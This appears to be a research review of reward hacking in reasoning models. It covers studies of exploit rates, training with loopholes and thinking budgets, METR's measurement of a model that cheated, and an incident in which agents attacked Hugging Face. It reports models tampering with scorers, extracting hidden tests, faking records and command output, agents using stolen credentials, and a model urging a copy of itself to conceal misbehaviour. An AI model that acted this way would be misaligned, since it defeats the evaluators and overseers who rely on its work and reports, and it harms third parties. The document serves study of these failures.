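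A model that stops too late could still use the signal to choose between answers. The probe shows that the information is present, but Zhang and colleagues did not alter the signal to see whether the model would then keep a worse answer. There is good evidence that something inside the model tracks correctness, but without such an experiment there is no direct evidence that the model uses it to evaluate answers in a search.

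### One general judge or many local ones

The second premise requires an evaluator that can score the model's possible actions in many kinds of situations. If a model had one general evaluator, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for the 8-billion-parameter model, as the percentage of comparisons in which each probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

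| Probe trained on | GSM8K, school mathematics | MATH, competition mathematics | AIME, harder competition mathematics | KnowLogic, logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% | 80% | 69% | 56% |
| MATH | 83% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
| KnowLogic | 77% | 74% | 81% | 67% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes do not transfer reliably between mathematics and logic. However, the probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to mathematics problems better than it ranked answers to logic puzzles, although the AIME figure is based on only 30 problems. Its probabilities transferred much less well, with an average error of 7 percentage points on logic puzzles and 17 to 31 points on mathematics. A model can compare two answers to the same problem using only the ranking, but it also needs accurate probabilities to decide whether to stop.

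The signal that a model has settled on an answer seems to transfer better. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect it on one set of mathematics problems, then applied them to harder mathematics, logic and science. The probes fired before the commitment boundary in at most 21% of chains and failed to fire in at most 2%. But a model can settle on a wrong answer, so these results are not evidence of a general signal of quality.

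Models most likely have a signal of correctness that is partly shared across subjects but varies in scale between them. The results don't fit a single general signal or a set of unrelated ones. The evidence for this partly shared signal comes only from questions with one checkable answer. None of these experiments tested whether a model has a comparable signal for actions such as deleting a file or emailing a customer, so the second premise remains largely unsupported for agents.

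## Controlled comparisons of reward hacking in reasoning models

When a task has a loophole, an agent can score well by doing the task honestly or by exploiting the loophole. Its choice is some evidence of what its evaluator tracks, even if nobody can locate that evaluator inside the model. If longer reasoning is deeper search, it should make reward hacking more common when the evaluator tracks the measured score and the exploit takes several steps to find. Researchers have compared models with different amounts of reinforcement learning, thinking budgets, or task lengths, but only the comparisons of thinking budgets test this prediction directly.

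### Models before and after reinforcement learning

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Two use programming problems, one with easy problems and the other with hard ones. In both, one test expects a wrong output, so a program can pass every test only by reproducing the mistake. In a data-entry job, one task's description is missing, and the model can satisfy a loose format check by making up an answer. A sales agent can reach its quota by logging an invalid sale. A customer-service agent can withhold its rating link from angry customers, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. In two multiple-choice settings, the prompt specifies which wrong or harmful answer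 will earn a high score.

Every frontier model in the study exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average exploitation rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

The training comparison used four pairs of open models, each with a model and a version that its developers had trained further to reason. The pairs were DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo-3 32B. In every pair, the version with more training exploited more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170% (56% for DeepSeek). Across models, the exploit rate rose by an average of 301% in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and by 43% in the other five.

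The smallest increase, 32%, came from the OLMo pair, where both models write long chains of thought. The developers had already trained the earlier one to imitate chains from QwQ-32B and R1. In the other three pairs, reinforcement learning introduced long reasoning while also reinforcing whatever earned reward, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Some of the increase also comes from greater competence, since the earlier models struggled to get far enough in complicated settings such as data entry to have a chance to hack.

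Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models a command line and Python and set them multi-step jobs in four areas: data pipelines, log analysis, speeding up code, and reconstructing records from several files. The loopholes came from common practice, such as keeping grading scripts and answer-related files where the agent can read them, and Thaman reports adding no artificial ones. Rules flagged exploits in the command logs, and a manual check confirmed 47 of 50 flagged runs. Each task had a harder version with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same exploits.

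| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
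| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Ability does not explain these differences, since o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly the same share of the standard tasks (87.9% and 88.5%). The most closely matched models in the table are DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining data. The 95% confidence intervals for their exploit rates do not overlap (0.1 to 2.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 10.0 to 18.5% for R1-Zero), and R1-Zero exploited far more in all four areas.

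Still, the two models differ in more than their reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made V3 mainly by fine-tuning the shared base model on examples, a stage that R1-Zero skipped. That fine-tuning may have suppressed exploits that the base model would have tried, which would explain part of the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, calls the comparison suggestive evidence from one model family and warns against pooling rates from different reports. The gap between DeepSeek's models does vary widely between suites. R1-Zero's rate here is 23 times V3's, but in the other suite, which used different tasks, R1's rate was only 56% higher than V3's.

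The samples are also small. Thaman ran ten instances per area for each model, with six scored steps in each, so a single exploit among those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%. A sample of that size cannot produce V3's reported rates of 0.4% to 0.8% in the four areas, so the figures must involve some averaging or additional runs. The individual percentages are therefore less precise than they look, though the gap between V3 and R1-Zero is probably too large for this to reverse it.

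Thaman found a difference in the same direction at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited more. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was also trained partly with reinforcement learning, had no exploits on the standard tasks, so other parts of training evidently matter too.

Among models that expose their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale. In one run, the model found a folder that probably held precomputed results and wrote that looking there would be quicker than scanning the logs. This rationale seems to compare two options, and it presents the exploit as ordinary efficiency. But a model can also write such a rationale after it has chosen an action, as in the experiments on tool choice, and 28% of the exploits had no explicit rationale.

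### Training with a known loophole

Comparisons of released models do not show whether their training rewarded exploits. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI published an early account of this problem. As Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues summarise it, models in training exploited flaws in coding environments, and one remedy was to patch the environments and rewards as exploits appeared. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) cite the same work for the further danger that a model under optimisation pressure learns to write misleading chains of thought to evade a monitor. To measure how much the reward contributes to exploitation, an experimenter needs two matched training runs, one with the loophole open and one with it closed.

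*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and asks for a general rule that separates the eastbound from the westbound, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A lax verifier checks only whether the output labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name will pass. A strict verifier renames the trains first, which makes the list fail but does not affect a general rule.

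One experiment compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each trained for about 500 steps, that differed only in the verifier used in training. For the copy trained with the lax verifier, the lax and strict scores separated at around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the copy trained with the strict verifier, the two scores stayed together. Both copies had the same reasoning budget, so the reward must account for the difference, although this is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

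*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) extends this to four environments with built-in loopholes. Models learned to behave safely only in test-like situations, to overstate how often their answers were correct, to copy text that scored well on an automatic metric, and to alter an exposed score field. Performance on the intended task sometimes held steady or improved, so ordinary monitoring could miss these exploits. The exploits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but they also spread from a capable model to others trained on its outputs. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning lasted longer than those learned through imitation.

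Models given a loophole do not always learn to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect verifiers, describes an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight models turned to hacking when trained with reinforcement learning alone, as did two of six that first learned to imitate another model's work, although only 1.2% of that work contained hacks. In the coding experiments of *SimHack* (2026), models that hacked more often at first did not necessarily turn to hacking sooner.

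*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines the ordinary weaknesses of existing tests. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, using five random seeds. One copy was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about a hundred extra ones. The original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests, and roughly 48% of these contained real bugs. But the share of programs that passed only the original tests did not grow during training, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. On new problems, the two copies scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

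So reinforcement learning does not always amplify the errors it rewards. A likely reason is that each of these bugs works on only one problem, while listing trains by name works on every puzzle. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

How a developer corrects the reward also affects hacking. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a stricter checker re-examined the eight groups of attempts with the lowest pass rates at each step of training on programming problems. Hacking was still at 46% late in training when the model received the stricter verdict as its reward, but fell to 0.04% when the model was penalized for exploits. Stricter judges have a similar but weaker effect where answers cannot be checked by running a program. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stronger judge reduced exploitation on medical and science questions but did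 not end it.

### Larger thinking budgets

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also ran six finished models with a low and a high reasoning budget. They used 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude models, and the provider's own low and high settings for the others. All six models exploited more often with the high budget, though the error bars overlapped for three. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models.

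The average also combines opposite effects. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploits. In the sales setting, the Claude models exploited less with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited more. Both Claude models had their highest rate, or tied for it, with reasoning switched off. Reasoning may lead a model to reconsider an exploit it would otherwise commit by habit, or it may help the model plan one. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the model and the task.

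Helff and colleagues saw a clearer increase when they gave GPT-5 mini 1,000 of the train puzzles at three levels of reasoning effort. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the lax verifier but failed the strict one.

| Effort | Tokens used | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | about 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 4.9 million | about 68% | 32 |
| High | 13.1 million | about 80% | 83 |

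With more reasoning, the model solved more puzzles honestly but also took more shortcuts. Among the puzzles it did not solve honestly, the share with a shortcut rose from zero to about 10% and then about 40%. This fits Helff and colleagues' suggestion that models fall back on shortcuts when the search for a real rule becomes too demanding. But long reasoning alone is not enough to produce shortcuts, since OLMo-3 7B used 17.8 million tokens on the same puzzles and took none.

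*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software repair tasks where the project's stored history could expose the official fix. The model read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, the model still tried to look up an answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. Its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1% after these changes.

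These percentages are consistent with 44 tasks, each run once per setting. That is a small sample, but an increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers routinely read a project's history, so whether the lookup counts as hacking depends on what the user asked for, but in a test of problem solving it clearly avoids the intended work.

The effect was probably weaker in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' suite partly because its exploits were easy to find. They deliberately chose exploits that require little skill, and the multiple-choice prompts revealed them. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, had to search for the fix. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word-guessing game Wordle with the solution in a file hidden at one of six levels of difficulty. The models used the file less often when it was better hidden, and two models used it every time at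 the easiest level and never at any other. But GPT-5.6 Sol is also a newer model with different training, so comparing its results with those of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues does not isolate the effect of how hard an exploit is to find.

An effort setting can also change how many actions an agent takes. On repair tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, its runs averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high. At extra-high effort it therefore had more chances to come across the fix, as well as more reasoning about what to do. Some of the extra effort went into honest work, since all eight models that Sun and colleagues compared checked their own work more at their highest effort level than at their lowest when the history was removed.

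### Longer and harder tasks

Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven, each using the output of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off. The jump occurs at five because, in all four areas, the fifth task is the first graded by a hidden test, so the agent cannot check its result before submitting it and has more incentive to make something up. If length alone were responsible, the rate should have kept rising at six and seven. The numbers are small here too, since each of the 13 models ran five chains per length, and the average of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

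The harder versions of single tasks give better evidence, because the available exploits stayed the same while the honest work grew from a median of 12 tool calls to 23. Every model exploited more on the harder versions, although the individual increases are not statistically significant for models that started near zero. Shortcuts also increased with difficulty in the train puzzles, from 40 across all models on the ten easier levels to 458 on the ten harder ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found invalid shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common mathematics problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Their definition of a shortcut is broader and includes guessing and numerical search where the problem calls for a derivation.

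These results suggest that a model compares the effort of doing a task honestly with the effort of using an exploit, or at least behaves as if it does. They do not show that longer reasoning causes exploits, because harder tasks both lengthen reasoning and make an honest attempt less likely to succeed.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer tasks. Coding agents had to build 30 complete programs, from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents worked with visible tests that covered one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the features. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of a reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

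This gap overstates hacking, because an agent that honestly builds every feature but fails to make them work together also produces a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits honest failure at least as well as skilled exploitation. But some exploits were unmistakable, such as a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs in place of code that did the work. More rounds of search guided by the visible tests did not close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse, as expected from the mathematics of overoptimization.

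### Why a hack can need less reasoning

Wang and colleagues detect hacking by how little reasoning it needs, which may seem odd if a large thinking budget helps a model to hack. Their method, TRACE, forces early answers, as in the experiments on when answers settle, but records the average reward at each cut-off point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of the chain used. If answers earn nothing until the model has used 20% of its chain, and an average reward of 0.9 from then on, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the same reward appears only after 90% of the chain, the score is 0.09.

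Wang and colleagues trained small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, in mathematics and programming environments with planted loopholes. In one, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. The TRACE score rose sharply once a model began to hack and stayed flat for a model trained without the loophole. The length of the chain of thought changed similarly in both models, because the hacking model still wrote out a plausible derivation. In one programming environment, the smallest model stopped writing a chain of thought.

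Wang and colleagues tested loopholes that the models had already learned to use. During training, some attempts found a loophole by chance and reinforcement learning then trained the models to use it regularly, so they did not have to search for it at test time. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to find a loophole first, which can take many steps even if using it takes only a few.

In one of Thaman's log-analysis tasks, o3 listed the files, found precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, whereas the honest solution takes about eight. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents worked for hours on large software projects. Their attempted exploits used 5 to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task, but several still took more than 30 steps. None of these attempts earned any reward, so the figures show how much work went into trying an exploit, not how much a successful one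 would need.

Chain length is therefore a poor indicator of whether a model is hacking. A long chain may contain an honest solution, a search for a loophole, or a habitual exploit surrounded by unnecessary text. TRACE catches the habitual exploit but would probably miss an exploit that the agent discovers near the end of its reasoning, because the reward would then appear as late as it does in an honest solution.

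### Separating depth from a reward that paid for exploits

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the hacking they saw came from exploits that training had reinforced and how much came from the style of reasoning that training produced. Helff and colleagues varied the training reward in one model and the thinking budget in another. An experimenter would have to vary both the reward and the budget in the same model to separate the two causes.

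That experiment would train two copies of a base model on the same tasks, with a loophole open for one copy and closed for the other. Each copy would then attempt unfamiliar tasks with several thinking budgets. The exploits in these tasks should range from obvious to well hidden, and a fixed limit on actions would keep a larger thinking budget from also giving the model more chances to try them.

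If depth alone leads to hacking, the copy trained without the loophole should exploit more as its budget grows, mainly where the exploits are hidden. If the training reward is responsible, the copy trained with the loophole should exploit more than the other even at the smallest budget, and the other copy's rate should stay low at every budget. The two causes could also work together, so that a larger budget increases hacking only in the copy trained with the loophole. This result would follow from the deeper-search argument if training shapes the evaluator and deeper search gives it more options to evaluate.

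Revealing the exploit in the prompt in some runs would separate a model's ability to find it from its tendency to use it. If a model with a small reasoning budget rarely uses a hidden exploit but often uses the same one when it is revealed, extra reasoning would matter mostly because it helps the model find the exploit. If extra reasoning also changes how often the model uses a revealed exploit, the budget affects the model's choice as well.

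The hardest part would be making sure the second copy's training has no loopholes. Zhang cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A developer who intends to reward only honest work may still reward exploits without noticing, so we can't infer from a released model's exploit rate what longer reasoning would do after training on sound rewards.

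## Reward hacking and instrumental behaviour seen in tests and incidents

In June 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests leading models, reported that OpenAI's o3 and other models had raised their scores by subverting the setup of their tasks. For example, on a task that measures a program's speed, a model might tamper with the clock instead of making the program faster. When asked about this behaviour, the models disavowed it.

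These disavowals are consistent with two explanations. A model may have learned one habit for scoring well on tasks and another for answering questions about honesty, without a single ranking of outcomes that explains both. Or it may consistently favour whatever earns a high rating. This would produce both behaviours, because a careless grader would reward the hack and almost any grader would reward the disavowal.

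The wording of the task also affects how often a model hacks. In *Reproducing METR’s RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, o3 attempted a task from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. A language model acting as judge flagged hacking in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction the author describes as more situational reduced the count to three in ten. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. The author also saw signs of test awareness in o3, so the new instruction may have changed o3's estimate of what the test rewarded.

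OpenAI's later models also cheated. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure its ability.

### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

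METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a disallowed strategy. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

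| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting cheating runs as failures may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it for work it avoided and produces an estimate extrapolated far beyond the longest task in the test. Discarding them leaves so little data that the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, based on other test scores and the long-term trend.

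After METR discarded the runs in which Sol tried to cheat, it had no data for several informative long tasks, so Sol must have tried to cheat in every run of those tasks. This fits Thaman's finding that models exploit more when honest work takes longer. But a model also takes more actions on long tasks, which gives it more chances to find a loophole, and METR did not vary Sol's thinking budget.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such conduct was overt enough to catch, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. It warned that if a future model shows much less of this conduct, the model may have learned to hide it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions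 as a result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program through one specified weakness. To pass, an agent must retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, so an agent given one of them can pass only by cheating.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another through an internal service, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI for six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning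 and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought.

According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents developed a way within four hours to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. They were reluctant to use it because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, by swapping the target programs for easier ones, tampering with the scorer, or falsifying their own records.

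The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next day, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

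The transcripts are not a fully reliable record. In about 7% of them, agents had faked the output of a command. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but could not rule out subtler cases. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. These problems make the evidence about the agents' reasons weaker than the evidence about their actions.

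### The agents' stated reasons

Wijk and colleagues had Sol label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
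| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are nearly tied, so the conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer depends more on a second classification. In that classification, about 60 agents were labelled as primarily wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 as primarily wanting solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not check the labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

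In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The motive found later is more plausible as the main one, because many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent his company observed "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

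As with tool choice, the stated reason may have come after the choice. But the agents' conduct gives this reason some independent support, since most of their projects before the attack also aimed to get the scorer to accept a cheat. One leading coordinator hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym programs. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, as one would expect if the attack was only a means to an end. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may only have run out of time.

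### Days of work toward one end

The agents took many instrumental actions, often several steps removed from a passing score. They gained internet access to find credentials, used the credentials to get into Hugging Face, and searched there for information that might help them get a flag accepted. They also built shared tools and set up automatic monitoring of unexplained restarts.

The effort also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this new agent. Agents developed rules for holding or vetoing one another's actions, and some later signed messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

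Some agents risked failing their own task so that others could learn about the scorer. One still had a large budget when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many of the volunteers, it had seen a flag produced by the shortcut and believed the scorer would disqualify it, so it thought it had little to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

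When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined in. This is strong evidence that the agents on the board converged on one project, but weak evidence about agents in general. Only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the board, and those that did had usually been given an impossible task and started looking for a way to cheat.

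### Refusals, vetoes and an assigned goal

One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept investigating with stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. A third proposed to the group that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the third complied.

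The vetoing agent had probably joined the attack, so it may have objected to writing a polite email while accepting stolen credentials. This could be coherent if it ranked deceiving a person as worse than breaking into a computer. But across the group, scruples affected conduct only rarely and unevenly. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. One reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued.

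The agents also differed in how they weighed their own task against the group's project. The agent that first proposed rigging a finished run to send back information about the scorer later deleted its own version because the agent might fail its task. Others took the same kind of risk. Some of this variation came from their circumstances, such as their remaining budget or whether they thought they were already disqualified, but it is still hard to attribute one fixed ranking of the two goals to all of them.

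Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful. New arrivals often took up whichever part of the work was under way without much deliberation. This looks more like following the group than carefully comparing plans. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

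The agents' goal of getting ExploitGym to record a pass came from the assignment, and there is no good evidence that they had a goal that would have outlasted the test. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about evading detection by people, though Sol may have missed or played down such reasoning. A hidden long-term goal would have given the agents more reason to deceive people. No agent tried to warn a human, and only three to six considered it.

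OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as pursuing their goal of solving the evaluation tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the same conduct misaligned with the goals of those tasks. Both descriptions are accurate if the agents were trying to pass the evaluation while OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could break into programs. The failing-tests example involved the same mismatch between what the agent pursued and what people wanted from it.

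### Training, shared discoveries and depth

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the role of training in this behaviour, and they could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained this model for persistence and for working with other agents. Part of that training took place while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Training may therefore have rewarded some of the behaviour seen in July, but neither report establishes that it did.

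Sol accounted for the other 5% or so. The reports don't include how many agents of each kind had the chance to attack, so this split doesn't mean that the internal model was more inclined to do so. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards on both models to measure their full ability, so neither was running as it would for customers.

Behaviour can also persist without a persistent goal in any one model, because later agents can build on results that earlier agents left behind. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service.

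Sharing discoveries also let the agents search deeper than any one of them could have alone. Suppose an attack takes three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An isolated agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is only about 0.1%. If the agents share every discovery, about 12 of them make the first one, all 1,200 can then work on the second, and the attack is almost certain to succeed. The real numbers are unknown, but Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones by itself.

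Like a single model's reasoning, the incident can be described as a search, with many agents generating options, posting the ones that worked, and extending one another's results. The depth of the search came from the number of agents and the days they had, as well as from each agent's reasoning. Nobody varied the thinking budget while holding the rest fixed, so the incident cannot show whether longer reasoning made any individual agent more persistent or more coherent. An experimenter could separate these causes by giving the same impossible tasks to isolated and connected agents, testing several thinking budgets in each group and keeping the limit on actions the same.

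## Experiments on whether longer reasoning makes errors more scattered

In a blog post, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google, proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If he is right, a highly capable AI is more likely to cause harm through erratic blunders than by relentlessly pursuing a wrong goal. The Hugging Face attack three years later was a contrasting case, in which hundreds of AI agents worked toward one goal for days.

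He gave two reasons besides the example of human beings. First, pursuing only one goal is a very strong constraint on a system, and it should get harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex. Second, when the language models of the time misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. Small changes in the prompt or the random seed often changed what they did.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

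Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking 14 scientists he knew for their judgements. Most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person both contributed to the list and ranked it, but nobody ranked both qualities. He did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

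Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities that ranked higher on average for intelligence ranked lower on average for coherence. Participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, not definitive.

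The question about coherence combined three ideas: how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A woman who raises children, paints and runs a business doesn't fit one simple goal, but she may do all three well. A thermostat does fit one simple goal, yet it will leave the room cold if someone puts it next to a hot lamp. Raters may have ranked simple things as coherent because their behaviour is easy to describe. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and only seem less so because we understand fewer of their actions.

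The choice of entities could also have produced part of the pattern. Companies that are neither clever nor well coordinated seldom become famous, so a list of well-known companies will include few of them, but it will include clever, disorganised companies and simple, disciplined ones. Intelligence and coherence would then look negatively related on the list even if they were unrelated among companies in general. This explanation works less well for animals, since a species doesn't have to be clever or coherent to be well known.

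Other replies accept the pattern but deny that it is reassuring. One commenter in the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that the argument also assumes that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it plans more coherently. People are a counterexample if they really are less coherent than the animals they drive to extinction. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this, writing that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

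### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that replaced these judgements with measurements. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same question many times and measured whether it failed in the same way each time.

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. Write the right answer as y = (1, 0, 0, 0). Write each attempt as f in the same way, so that choosing B gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and let m be the average of f over all attempts. The difference between the right answer and an attempt has two parts:

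y − f = (y − m) + (m − f)

Squaring the length of both sides gives

|y − f|² = |y − m|² + 2(y − m)·(m − f) + |m − f|²

Averaged over all attempts, the middle term is zero, because f averages to m. This leaves

average of |y − f|² = |y − m|² + average of |m − f|²

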